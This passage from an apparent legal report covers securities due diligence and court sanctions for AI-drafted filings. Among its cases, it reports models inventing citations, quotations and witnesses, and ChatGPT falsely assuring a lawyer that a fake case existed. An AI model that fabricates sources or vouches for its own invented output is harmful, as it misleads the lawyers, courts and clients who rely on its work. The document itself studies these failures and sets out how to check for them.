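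Nobody then compared the answers with the records. Ballard sent a junior lawyer, Stanton, to read the minutes and major contracts. Stanton spent one day at the company, and the only "major contract" he could later remember seeing was an insurance policy. The other seven underwriters did nothing and relied on Drexel.

Drexel argued that a reasonable person may trust a company's officers, as its directors normally do. McLean rejected the comparison because directors put officers in a position of trust, whereas an underwriter is in some ways on the opposite side from them. Officers want the sale to happen, and what they tell an underwriter may be too enthusiastic or false. He added that if underwriters could avoid liability by accepting management's account, the right to sue them would give investors no more protection than the right to sue the company. All the underwriters lost on the unaudited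 parts. Drexel had delegated the reading of documents to its lawyers, so it had to bear the consequences of their failure.

The auditors, Peat Marwick, lost too. Berardi, who did most of the audit work, was about thirty, not yet a certified public accountant and working as a senior accountant for the first time. He counted an alley called Heavenly Lanes as sold. He had also seen references to Capitol Lanes, which BarChris was operating itself, but never realised that it was the same alley. A cost card for the job carried both names, but he had taken the costs from a different record. In May 1961 he spent 20½ hours reviewing what had changed since the audit, and accepted what McLean called "glib answers".

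McLean did not blame Berardi for every error. Another alley in the accounts had not been sold either, but there was no sign of a record that would have alerted him, so his investigation of that item was reasonable. The defence depended on whether available evidence would have exposed the mistake and whether a careful accountant would have looked at it.

The ruling makes it hard to defend a review of a model's draft that consists only of reading it and asking whether it looks right, since Grant and Drexel both did more than that and still fell short. A reviewer who asks the model to confirm its own figures is probably in a weaker position than Drexel was, because Kircher at least knew the company. McLean left the amount of checking to be judged case by case, but his test of what is "easily verifiable" may become more demanding as software improves. In 1961, comparing every customer contract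 with the backlog figure would have taken days. If a tool can now find the contracts and match them to the figure in an hour, a court could well expect somebody to do it.

### Red flags in audited accounts

The more lenient test for expertised portions has a limit, as underwriters learned after the telecommunications company WorldCom collapsed. From early 2001, its managers hid operating costs by recording them as capital spending. The company later restated its accounts, with adjustments of about $76 billion. Investors sued the banks that had underwritten its bond offerings of May 2000 and May 2001. The Citigroup defendants settled for $2.575 billion. The remaining banks asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that they could rely on the work of WorldCom's auditor, Arthur Andersen.

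Judge Cote (2004), in *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, refused most of that request. WorldCom's largest expense was carrying calls and data, which it reported as 43% of revenue for 1999. The investors calculated that this ratio was significantly lower than those of its two closest competitors, AT&T and Sprint, in a fiercely competitive market. Cote held that a jury could treat the gap as a red flag, a fact that would put a reasonable person on notice that a statement may be wrong. If the gap was a red flag, the banks had to investigate the figures even though Andersen had audited them.

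The banks said that the gap was public knowledge and that nobody else had taken it as a sign of fraud. Cote answered that underwriters must apply their own expertise to public information. She also rejected the banks' argument that only clear and direct notice of an accounting problem counts as a red flag. But she disagreed with the investors that the borrowing of the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, was a red flag. He had borrowed heavily against his WorldCom shares and badly needed the price to stay up. Cote accepted that this gave him a motive to falsify the accounts, but held that a motive was not a red flag without some reason to think him untrustworthy.

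The banks relied on Andersen's comfort letters for the quarterly accounts, which Andersen had not audited. In a comfort letter, an auditor tells the underwriters that a limited review found no problems. Cote called the letters important evidence but insufficient on their own, because a limited review does not make the figures expertised and the banks still had to investigate. She was deciding only whether the case needed a trial, so she did not find any bank liable.

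The banks argued that WorldCom's managers had hidden the fraud so well that no investigation would have uncovered it. Cote held that an underwriter that investigates reasonably and finds nothing wins, but one that fails to investigate loses even if the search would have been pointless. By the same reasoning, an underwriter that left a model's draft unchecked could not defend itself by showing that the error was too subtle for a human to catch.

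Errors in a draft can also be red flags. Suppose a reviewer finds that the model cited a market study that does not exist. Deleting the sentence fixes that error, but a prudent person who knew that the model had invented one source in this document would check the others more thoroughly. Cote noted that earlier courts required underwriters to "look deeper and question more" when they met a warning sign. It is less clear whether the general knowledge that models make mistakes is itself a red flag. That knowledge probably adds little for ordinary text, which people have to investigate anyway.

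Underwriters sometimes succeed with a due diligence defence. Cote described *Feit v. Leasco* (1971), in which the underwriters passed "just barely" after studying the company's financial data, minutes and major agreements, questioning its main bank, and going through the registration statement line by line. Underwriters who won a later case had held more than twenty meetings with management, contacted suppliers, customers and distributors, and followed up every doubtful answer.

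### What the auditor answers for

In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, decided how Section 11 applies to auditors. Bloom Energy, a fuel cell maker, had gone public in 2018 at $15 a share. It later concluded that its accounting for certain leases was wrong and corrected its accounts, and the share price fell 13.8% the next day. Buyers of the shares argued that the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), was strictly liable for the errors because it had certified the accounts.

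In *Hunt v. PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP*, Judge Smith (2025) rejected this. The company prepares its accounts and the auditor certifies them. An accountant who prepared the accounts may not certify them as an independent auditor. Certifying requires a reasonable investigation and reasonable grounds for belief, which is a negligence standard, and does not guarantee that the accounts are free from error. Smith added that treating auditors as if they had prepared the accounts would make audits "prohibitively expensive".

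The court dismissed the claim against PwC because an audit report is a statement of opinion. PwC had raised no due diligence defence, so it did not win by proving that it had been careful. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), a sincere opinion that turns out to be wrong is not an untrue statement of fact. An opinion can create liability only if the speaker did not hold it, if it contained false supporting facts, or if it was misleading because it left out facts. Morgan Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Confirms Securities Act of 1933 Does Not Impose Strict Liability* (2025) notes that the court had not previously considered *Omnicare* in a Section 11 claim against an auditor. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the buyers' appeal and gave no reasons, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Review Ninth Circuit Decision Limiting Auditor Liability*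 (2026). Courts in other parts of the country therefore remain free to disagree.

This could mean that the negligence standard matters in fewer cases than it seems to. A careless auditor who sincerely believes the accounts may escape liability before a court considers how well they investigated. Buyers would have to argue that the report was misleading for another reason, such as a false statement that the audit met professional standards. In *BarChris*, decided long before *Omnicare*, the judge went straight to what Peat Marwick had checked.

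Under the statute, only the issuer cannot use the due diligence defence, and McLean judged every BarChris director by that defence. One sentence in Smith's opinion therefore needs careful reading, because it groups company directors with issuers as strictly liable.

The court also held that Bloom's own classification of the leases was an opinion, because it depended on judgments such as how long a new type of fuel cell would last. Even an issuer's strict liability therefore covers facts but not honest judgments. An AI model, however, can write "we believe our customer base is well diversified" when no manager has considered the question. *Omnicare* protects beliefs that somebody sincerely holds, so the company would presumably have to identify people who read the sentence attentively and agreed with it.

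### Whether a model can be an expert

A model is very unlikely to count as an expert under Section 11. An expert must be an accountant, engineer, appraiser or other "person whose profession gives authority" to what they state, and must have consented to being named. SEC rules require written consent, filed with the registration statement. A model has no profession and cannot give binding consent. If it did count as an expert, directors and underwriters could accept its statements unless they had reason to doubt them.

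Some of the BarChris defendants similarly claimed that the whole registration statement was expertised because two law firms had prepared or reviewed it. McLean called this an unreasonable reading of the statute and held that only the auditors were experts, and only for the figures they had certified. If a qualified lawyer's drafting does not turn ordinary text into an expertised portion, a model's drafting is unlikely to do so.

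Accuracy is only part of the reason directors face a lenient test when they rely on an expert. Buyers can sue an expert who consents over that part of the prospectus, and the expert must prove that they investigated it. Investors therefore give up some checking by the directors in exchange for a professional who answers for the statement. If directors could rely on a model in the same way, investors would lose that checking without gaining anyone who answers for the statement, even if models could one day value property more accurately than human appraisers.

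A person can still take responsibility for a model's output. An appraiser could use a model to value a company's warehouses, check the result and consent to being named. The valuation would then be expertised, and the appraiser would have to defend it. In principle, an AI company might consent to being named for an analysis its model produced, but it would have to show that its profession gives the analysis authority, and it would accept liability to every buyer. Consent alone might not be enough. Cote explained that an auditor's limited review of quarterly accounts does not become expertised even with written consent, because the SEC has excluded such reviews.

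The rules on copied material have a less obvious gap, because the lenient test also covers text that purports to be an extract from an expert's report or an official document. Suppose a model invents a quotation and attributes it to a government report on the battery market. A director who had no reason to doubt the quotation might have a defence without opening the report, because the passage purported to come from an official source. This reading follows the wording of the statute, but it would reward people for not checking the quotation against the report. A court could avoid that result by holding that anyone who knows a model supplied the quotation has reasonable ground to doubt it until someone checks it.

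### Whether anyone can rely on a tool

Under Rule 176, a defendant can point to reasonable reliance on the company's officers, its staff and "others whose duties should have given them knowledge" of the facts. "Others" is broad, but a drafting model has no duties in the ordinary sense, and its role doesn't ensure that it has seen the right records. The rule's list of circumstances is open-ended, though, so a court could still consider the use of a tool. As of 2004, no court had ever been asked to interpret the rule, according to legal scholarship that Cote quoted.

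Whether an AI tool counts as part of the underwriter's investigation probably depends on how it is used. If a model drafts the customer section and the underwriter accepts it, the section still needs to be investigated. A separate tool can be part of that investigation if the underwriter's staff use it to search every sales contract, then open the ones it flags and a sample of the rest. They may well do better than Stanton did in his one day at BarChris, but they would need a reason to trust the search, such as a test showing that it finds contracts they already know about.

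Reliance on people who used a model is harder to assess. An outside director would normally be entitled to some trust in what the finance chief says about the company's sales, because the finance chief's duties should give them that knowledge. If the finance chief passed on a model's answer without saying so, the director's reliance may still be reasonable. It would be much less reasonable if the director knew that a model had written the section and never asked who had checked it.

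Underwriters are unlikely to be excused for a poor investigation because a prospectus was prepared quickly. In the early 1980s, the SEC let established companies incorporate their existing reports into a short registration statement, which cut preparation from weeks to as little as hours. Underwriters complained that they no longer had time to investigate and that companies would choose banks that asked fewer questions. The SEC refused to exempt them from liability for the incorporated reports. Cote recounts that it accepted they might need new methods but insisted that these be "equally thorough", and reminded them that nobody forces an underwriter to proceed before it has finished investigating. Whether underwriters can still be effective gatekeepers at that pace is a separate question, but a bank that receives a complete draft from a model in a few minutes, as Goldman's chief executive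 described, should expect the same legal standard to apply.

### An example with a miscounted customer

Suppose a company sells 10 million shares to the public at $20 each. Its largest customer brings in 40% of its revenue but buys through three subsidiaries, which account for 15%, 14% and 11%. The model that drafts the prospectus treats the subsidiaries as separate customers and writes that no customer accounts for more than 15% of revenue. A year later the customer leaves, and the shares are worth $14 when the buyers sue.

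Damages start from the price the buyer paid, up to the offering price. The court subtracts the shares' value at the time the suit began, or the sale price if the buyer had already sold them. If the buyer sells during the lawsuit, the court uses that sale price only if it reduces the damages.

| Buyer | Damages per share |
|---|---|
| Paid $20 and still holds the shares | $6 |
| Paid $20 and sold at $17 before the suit | $3 |
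| Paid $20 and sold at $16 during the suit | $4 |
| Paid $20 and sold at $10 during the suit | $6 |
| Paid $23 on the market and still holds the shares | $6 |

In the simplest case, all the buyers paid $20, still hold their shares and can sue, and the error caused the whole fall. The damages are then 10 million × $6, or $60 million. If the defendants could prove that $2 of the fall came from something else, such as a general drop in the market, the damages would be $40 million.

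Most defendants are jointly and severally liable, so buyers can collect the full $60 million from any one of them, but only once. A defendant who pays can seek contribution from others who would have been liable if sued, unless the payer committed fraud and the others did not.

The company owes $60 million, however long its staff spent reviewing the draft. It could argue that the statement was immaterial, but that argument is hopeless when the true figure is 40%. Calling the statement an opinion would not help either, because a customer's share of revenue is arithmetic once someone has identified the customer.

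The finance chief signed the registration statement and must prove that they made a reasonable investigation. If they knew that the three subsidiaries belonged to one group, they are in Kircher's position and have no defence. If they did not know, they would need to show that they did something like trace the sentence back to the sales ledger and check who owned the biggest accounts. That information is usually easy to find, especially for the head of finance. Arguing that the model produced the figure and it looked plausible would almost certainly fail.

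**An outside director** has the same burden, but Rule 176 lets the court consider their more distant role. Auslander and Rose lost because they took the officers' word that the prospectus was correct. A director who read the customer section, asked how the company had calculated the 15% and saw evidence that someone had checked the ownership of large accounts would have a much better case, even without opening the ledger. An outside director also usually owes less, because under 15 U.S.C. 78u-4(f) one who did not knowingly break the law generally pays only a share of the damages that matches their responsibility. If the jury put that share at 5%, the director would owe $3 million, or somewhat more if other defendants could not pay.

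**The underwriter** needs independent evidence. It could ask for a list of the largest customers with their parent companies, read the main contracts and telephone a few buyers. Relying on the draft and management's assurances would repeat Drexel's mistake. An underwriter's liability is capped at the offering price of the shares it underwrote, so a bank that took 1 million shares would owe at most $20 million. That is a third of the damages, although the bank sold only a tenth of the shares. Because the damages are 30% of the $200 million raised, the cap helps only underwriters with less than 30% of the offering. A lead underwriter can lose the cap if it knowingly took a benefit from the company that the other underwriters did not share in proportion.

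**The auditor** is not responsible for the business description, so it is not liable under Section 11 for an error that appears only there. But US accounting rules also require the notes to the accounts to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of revenue, and companies known to be under common control count as one customer. If the notes give the correct 40%, the prospectus contradicts itself, and everyone who signed it without comparing the two passages will struggle to prove that they investigated reasonably. If the notes repeat the model's mistake, the other defendants can rely on the audit for the notes unless they had reason to doubt them, but they must still defend the business description. The auditor would then have to show that it investigated reasonably, for instance by checking who owned the largest accounts. In the Ninth Circuit, it could first argue, as PwC did, that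 its report was only an opinion.

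## Checking an AI-drafted court filing

Rule 11 does not list what a reasonable inquiry must include. The judge in *BarChris* asked what was easily verifiable, and few things are easier to verify than a citation, because the source is public and its wording is fixed. Since 2023, judges have filled in much of the detail by questioning lawyers whose AI-drafted briefs contained errors. In the leading cases the lawyers had checked little or nothing, so the rulings make clear what falls short but only partly establish what a careful lawyer must do.

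### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that time limit. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue the point, then provide supporting cases, then show him more. ChatGPT produced names, reference numbers and excerpts for decisions that did not exist.

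Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the response under penalty of perjury and filed it on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had read it for "flow" and large grammatical errors. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years, and did not open any of the cited cases.

The lawyers then had several chances to correct the filing. On March 15, Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions they could not find. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew anything. In April the court ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. He got more time by falsely saying that he was on vacation, then swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written. LoDuca attached only excerpts of the invented decisions and admitted in the affidavit that one case could not be found. Schwartz did not acknowledge until May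 25 that the cases came from ChatGPT.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel found on June 22, 2023 that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He needed that finding because he had raised the question of sanctions himself. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind New York's federal judges, requires a judge who starts Rule 11 proceedings to find subjective bad faith. When the opponent asks for sanctions, it is enough that the lawyer's inquiry was unreasonable, but the opponent must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper.

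Castel found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing after making no inquiry, whereas an inattentive inquiry might have been merely unreasonable. LoDuca also knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with this area of law. Castel found bad faith on Schwartz's part because he had looked for one of the decisions, "Varghese", failed to find it and kept quiet. Castel treated this as wilful blindness, which he called conscious avoidance, and wrote that "poor and sloppy research" alone would not have been bad faith. He also counted the lawyers' false statements against them, including Schwartz's claim that ChatGPT had only "supplemented" his research, when it was the sole source of his arguments.

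Reading the excerpts would have exposed the problem. "Varghese" began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a complaint by a different man, whom an airline had denied a seat on an overbooked flight.

Castel did not require signers to do all the research themselves. He distinguished the case from *Braun v. Zhiguo Fu* (2015), in which a junior lawyer signed a complaint that wrongly described the client as a shareholder. The lawyer had relied on the client's signed verification, a partner's dealings with the client and the firm's files, and had no reason to suspect any of them. The judge in *Braun* imposed no sanction. LoDuca, by contrast, did not ask Schwartz about his research and ignored the warnings when they came.

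### Fletcher v. Experian

Avianca's lawyers could expose most of the fake cases in *Mata* by searching for them. More recent errors are often harder to spot. On February 18, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, addressed a brief full of such errors.

A trial judge ordered a lawyer, Shawn Jaffer, and his firm to pay about $33,000 of their opponents' legal fees for bringing an identity-theft case without even a minimal investigation. Jaffer appealed, and Heather Hersh, a lawyer at the same firm, signed the reply brief. The appeal succeeded because the Fifth Circuit held that Jaffer deserved a fuller chance to defend his investigation. But the judges had noticed errors in Hersh's brief, and in December 2025 they ordered her to explain "whether and how she verified" its contents.

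As Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, recounts, the order listed 16 fabricated quotations. The brief attributed 15 of them to nine real decisions, including four to *Fox v. Vice*, a 2011 Supreme Court ruling on legal fees. It attributed the other one to a brief by Bridgecrest, a lender on the opposing side. The order also listed five further misrepresentations:

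| What Hersh's brief said | What the judges found |
|---|---|
| *Edwards v. General Motors* says how appeal courts review sanctions that a judge imposed unprompted and without notice | The decision mentions neither that kind of sanction nor that kind of review |
| In *In re Deepwater Horizon*, the Fifth Circuit refused to let informal notice replace the required procedure | The decision has no apparent connection with the point |
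| Under *United States v. Miller*, government-issued fraud documents create a presumption about the evidence | The judges could not find this in the decision |
| *Lewis v. Brown & Root* reversed sanctions for lack of evidence of improper intent | The decision affirmed the sanctions |
| Nobody ever served a formal Rule 11 motion | Bridgecrest served one at least 21 days before filing it |

Hersh first replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and believed they were accurate. The judges did not believe this explanation and asked five more questions. It might have been a fair one if true, since a lawyer who copies a sentence from an opinion has at least opened it, even if the online copy is faulty.

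The first was when Hersh had learned of the errors. She said she learned of them when the court pointed them out, and the judges accepted this. Elrod added that Hersh should have told the court immediately and asked to file a corrected brief if she had found them at any time in the three months before the order.

They next asked which public versions of the cases she had used, and she named Google Scholar, CourtListener, Justia, FindLaw, Casetext and vLex. Google Scholar has no case summaries that could have misled her. The court read the summaries on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw and found none of the false quotations. Casetext and vLex are generative AI products, so if the quotations came from either one, it was misleading to call the sources public versions of the cases.

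When asked whether she had used AI and how she had verified the citations, Hersh admitted using it, but only to "help organize and structure" her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges did not find this credible. She did not describe any steps to verify the facts in the brief, "so the court concludes that she took none".

The last two questions were about what caused the errors. Hersh did not explain how a public copy of a case could have produced false statements about her own lawsuit, such as the claim that nobody had served a Rule 11 motion. She blamed "paraphrased summaries" for the false quotations but could not identify any, and the judges searched and found none.

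The court concluded from these answers that a model had written much or all of the brief and that Hersh had not checked it. Inferring this from her silence seems fair, because only she knew what she had done and the court had asked her twice. The errors also supported this conclusion, since anyone who had opened *Fox v. Vice* to compare the quotations would have had four chances to notice that something was wrong.

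The Fifth Circuit had earlier decided that it needed no special certificate for AI-drafted filings. Here it relied on two existing powers, an appellate rule against "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar" and its inherent power to punish abuse of the court process. Because Hersh's side had won, it mattered that neither power required the court to decide whether her legal arguments were warranted, as Rule 11 would have.

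### What a satisfactory answer would have contained

Orders from the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, indicate what judges want to see. In March 2026, in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Judge Bush, 2026), the court sanctioned two lawyers whose briefs contained more than two dozen fake citations or misrepresentations. According to LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the court had ordered them to supply copies of every cited case from the legal databases Westlaw or LexisNexis, with the quoted words highlighted. They also had to say who wrote the briefs, whether that person used AI and how they checked the citations. The lawyers contested the order instead of answering it. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* explains that the court held its questions did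 not breach the confidentiality of lawyers' communications with clients or of their preparatory work.

By that standard, a satisfactory answer from Hersh would have identified the tool and the passages it wrote. For each quotation, she would have supplied the opinion with the quoted words marked, or admitted that the opinion did not contain them. For each disputed proposition, she would have cited the page she had read and explained why she thought it supported the point. She would have cited the docket, the court's list of filings, for her statement about the Rule 11 motion. She would also have said who did the checking, when, and how the errors got through.

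A lawyer who has filed a false quotation cannot honestly supply a highlighted copy of the words, because no judge wrote them. Her best answer is therefore to describe a check she really made and exactly where it fell short. For instance, she might say that she compared every quotation with the opinions on Monday, had a model shorten the brief on Tuesday and did not compare them again. A court would probably still call that inquiry unreasonable if there were 21 errors, but it could well accept it if there were only one.

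### A draft from a commercial legal tool

Steven Howe, the lawyer in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (April 3, 2026), answered much more candidly than Hersh did. The trial court had appointed him to represent John Farris, who was appealing the increase in his sentence for his leading role in drug trafficking. A member of Howe's staff uploaded the trial documents to CoCounsel, the AI tool on Westlaw, which produced a first draft. Howe then worked in the same file for six hours. He prepared the reply brief in the same way.

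The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. Two were attributed to the Sixth Circuit's own decisions and the third to the official commentary on federal sentencing. All the sources were real, but the judges could find nothing similar to the quoted words in any relevant authority.

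The brief also misrepresented both decisions. In *United States v. Washington*, the court upheld the kind of sentence increase Farris was challenging, but the brief said the court had reversed it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court overturned an increase over a narrow question of how to count under the rule, and the defendant had conceded that he was a supervisor. The brief said the court had overturned the increase because nothing showed that he supervised anyone.

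Howe admitted all of this and accepted full responsibility. His account covered most of what the court had asked, including the six hours he spent on the draft, but those hours did not amount to verification. A lawyer can spend a day improving a draft's argument without opening any of the cases. The court held that Howe had fallen short by not verifying the output and by leaving "staff" to supervise it. It replaced him and ordered new briefs, which delayed his client's appeal.

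### Six steps for checking a filing

None of these courts prescribed a complete procedure. The Sixth Circuit did say that lawyers must "carefully examine the accuracy of every citation", which leaves little room for checking a sample. The errors in the cases imply six steps:

| Step | Error it catches | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Open the full text of every cited source | Reliance on a model's excerpt or summary | The checker can find only part of the text, or none |
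| Confirm that the name, reference number, court and date belong to the same source | Invented source | A search finds nothing, or a different case |
| Compare every quotation with the original | False quotation | The words are missing or altered |
| Read enough to confirm the proposition | Misrepresented authority | The source does not discuss the point, or the court decided the opposite |
| Look up what later courts did with the decision | Omission of a reversal or overruling | A later court reversed, vacated or overruled it |
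| Compare each statement of fact with the case record | False account of the evidence or proceedings | The exhibit or docket entry differs, or does not exist |

**Confirming that a source exists** takes more than searching for its name. One fake case in *Mata*, "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines", shared its name with a real Supreme Court decision from 1996, so a hurried checker who searched by name would have found the real decision and might have stopped there. The invented "Varghese" had the reference number of one real case, *J.D. v. Azar*, and the docket number of another. Asking the model is not a reliable check either. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real, the reply was that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw.

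In *Mata*, checking that the cited decisions existed would have caught six invented decisions that the lawyers later acknowledged. The same check would have caught none of the 21 errors in *Fletcher*, because every decision the order listed was real. Comparing quotations with the decisions would have caught 16 of those errors, reading the decisions to see whether they supported the propositions cited would have caught another four, and checking the docket would have caught the last one. Checking only that the decisions existed would have found nothing wrong with Howe's briefs either.

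Some briefs cite fake cases and also misrepresent real ones. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, opposing counsel found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. Deleting the fake cases would have left the fictitious quotations in place. In *Mata*, Castel noted that only one of the real decisions fully supported the point it was cited for, and one other partly supported its point.

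**Comparing quotations** with their sources is mechanical, and software can do much of it, but even an experienced reader cannot rely on judgment instead. One sentence that Hersh's brief attributed to *Fox v. Vice* limited defendants to recovering the fees they would not have incurred "but for the frivolous claim". The Supreme Court adopted that principle in *Fox*, so a lawyer who knew the case well would have found nothing odd in the sentence, but the wording was false. The checker also needs to read the text around each quotation, because a quotation can mislead even when every word in it is genuine. Castel cited an earlier case in which a court admonished a lawyer for cutting words out of a passage in a way that misrepresented the holding.

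**Confirming the proposition** takes the most judgment. Sometimes the outcome alone exposes the error, as with *Lewis* and *Washington*, where the briefs had the result backwards. A word search can also help. *Edwards* never mentions sanctions that a judge imposed unprompted, so it cannot support a rule about them. But the error in Howe's description of *Anthony* shows up only in the court's reasons, because the court did overturn the sentence increase. A sensible minimum is to read the cited page, the result and enough of the facts and reasoning to see whether the court was deciding the same question. If the draft gives no page number, the checker has to find the passage, and failing to find one is a reason to remove the citation.

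**Checking that a decision is still good law** means using a citator, a database service that lists later rulings affecting a decision. A case can exist, contain the quoted words and support the proposition, but still be useless because a higher court set it aside. Courts expected lawyers to check for this long before language models existed. Castel mentions a 1993 ruling in which a judge admonished a lawyer who had not disclosed that the only decision he cited had been vacated on appeal.

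**Checking facts against the record** is easy to overlook because people tend to think of AI errors as fake cases. Hersh's brief was wrong about whether her opponent had served a motion. The lawyers in *Whiting* made a similar mistake when they argued that a trial judge had imposed sanctions unprompted and without proper notice. The city had in fact filed a motion expressly asking for them. According to LawSites, this undermined the client's whole argument about fair procedure. Charlotin's database also lists a January 2026 case in Maryland with one fabricated and four misrepresented "exhibits or submissions". Searching court decisions would not expose these errors, so the checker needs the docket, the exhibits and the transcripts, and should be able to put a page reference beside every factual sentence.

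These steps work only if they are done on the version that the lawyer files. A model asked to tighten the brief after the check may alter a quotation or drop an exception, so the affected passages must be checked again. Corrections also need to be checked. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in Charlotin's database, a lawyer used three AI tools, including CoCounsel, to prepare an outline, and colleagues at two firms put its false citations into a brief. After a court-appointed official pointed out two problems, the firms filed a revised brief that still contained six AI-generated errors, which suggests that they had fixed what he mentioned without checking the rest. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* cited false authorities again in his response to the judge's order and in a new brief. Judge Failla, who does not object to lawyers using AI for research and writing, eventually imposed sanctions that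 ended the case (*Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation*, National Law Review, 2026).

These steps do not cover decisions that the draft leaves out. The professional rules in most states require lawyers to tell the court about binding decisions directly against their client if the other side has not. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT only for cases that supported his side, and Castel observed that LoDuca never asked Schwartz whether he had found any against it. A lawyer with an AI-drafted filing needs to search separately for opposing decisions, preferably before becoming attached to the draft's argument.

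### The common excuses

**Not knowing that models invent things** was most plausible as an excuse in early 2023. Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up". Castel rejected his claim to have believed this until May, because by then Schwartz had read Avianca's brief, had failed to find "Varghese" himself and had realised that the court could not find the cases either. In 2026, Elrod wrote that if ignorance had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". Howe told the Sixth Circuit that he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel and had never been disciplined in a 40-year career. The court answered that lawyers should not use a technology without knowing how it can produce inaccuracies.

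The Sixth Circuit held in *Farris* that the duty to understand a tool's risks applies even to **legal research products** from "trusted legal technology providers". Relying on these products sounds more defensible because lawyers have always trusted Westlaw and LexisNexis for the text of decisions, but accepting what a model writes about an opinion is different from copying the opinion from a database on the same website. The court cited a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Demir contrasts this with a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models in an earlier study. The tools have changed since then, so the figures are a poor guide to current error rates, but Howe's briefs show that the problem had not disappeared.

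Using a research product may even weaken the excuse. Howe's tool was part of the same service that holds the full text of *Washington* and *Anthony*, so he could have opened both decisions in a few minutes. In New York's *Cassata* litigation, a supervising lawyer whose junior had filed an AI-generated brief said he believed the firm had recently acquired an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw. The New York State Bar Association calls this "perhaps" a misplaced excuse, a hedge that seems too lenient after *Farris*.

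Lack of access to a good database is also a weak excuse for not checking a filing. Schwartz's firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account, but he admitted knowing about free websites where anyone could enter a reference number and read the decision.

A deadline has some legal basis as an excuse for incomplete checking. An inquiry must be reasonable "under the circumstances", and the rulemakers' note on the 1983 version of Rule 11 lists the time available as a factor. A lawyer with two days to answer an emergency motion cannot investigate every fact. But that reasoning applies poorly to citations, because a lawyer who has time to open only five cases can cite just those five. They can also ask for an extension, as Mata's lawyers did successfully more than once.

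Courts have given little weight to time pressure as an excuse for filing unchecked AI citations. In *Kaur v. Desso* (Northern District of New York, 2025), a lawyer used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4 for research and drafting, then pleaded illness and a deadline, but he knew such tools fabricate citations and had not vetted the brief. A federal court in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that two lawyers had breached their duties by filing unchecked AI citations, and aimed its order at others tempted by "the easy way" to meet "economic and time goals".

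Receiving a colleague's draft late may matter more to a lawyer's penalty than to whether the judge finds a violation. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The magistrate judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken the professional rules, but fined only the other two.

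Hersh said she had used AI only for style, but the judges did not believe her. If her explanation had been true, the model would have replaced accurate quotations while reorganising her paragraphs. This can happen because a model that rewrites a passage also regenerates the quotations in it. Her brief would still have contained 16 false quotations, and comparing the final version with the opinions would still have exposed them. She needed to make that comparison before signing, regardless of how the errors arose.

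## Signing a statement of what one saw, did or knows

A witness who signs an affidavit, a sworn written statement of facts, often has no document to check it against, whereas anyone can check a quotation in a brief by opening the decision it came from. If the affidavit states that a traffic light was red, the only evidence for that may be the witness's memory, and the court wants the affidavit because nobody else has that memory. Under Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an affidavit supporting or opposing summary judgment, which decides a case without a trial, must be "made on personal knowledge".

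A model that drafts a witness's statement about a car crash has no personal knowledge of the crash. If the witness's notes leave out the other car's speed, the model may add a plausible figure, and the witness then has to decide whether they remember that figure or it just sounds right. This is harder than comparing two texts, because reading the draft may change the memory they are checking it against.

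Some of these documents have more outside support than others:

| Document | What the signer vouches for | What a checker can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Eyewitness affidavit | What they saw and heard | Often nothing |
| Expert declaration | Their opinion and the basis for it | The studies and data it cites |
| Police report | What the officer saw and did | Body-camera footage, if the camera caught it |
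| Clinical note | What the patient said, and what the clinician found and decided | A recording, if anyone kept it |

### Invented witnesses in a murder appeal

In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court dealt with invented testimony in a case that had a trial record. Stephen Aarons, a Santa Fe lawyer, was appealing Oscar Renee Sandoval's conviction for murdering the mother of his children. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, his main brief contained made-up police testimony and "wholly fabricated witnesses". The brief apparently included statements that the gunman wore dark pants and a white shirt.

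The court fined Aarons $5,000, held him in contempt for failing to verify the filing and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. He called it an honest mistake and said he had not understood the extent to which AI could invent facts. A public defender has taken over the appeal, which is pending.

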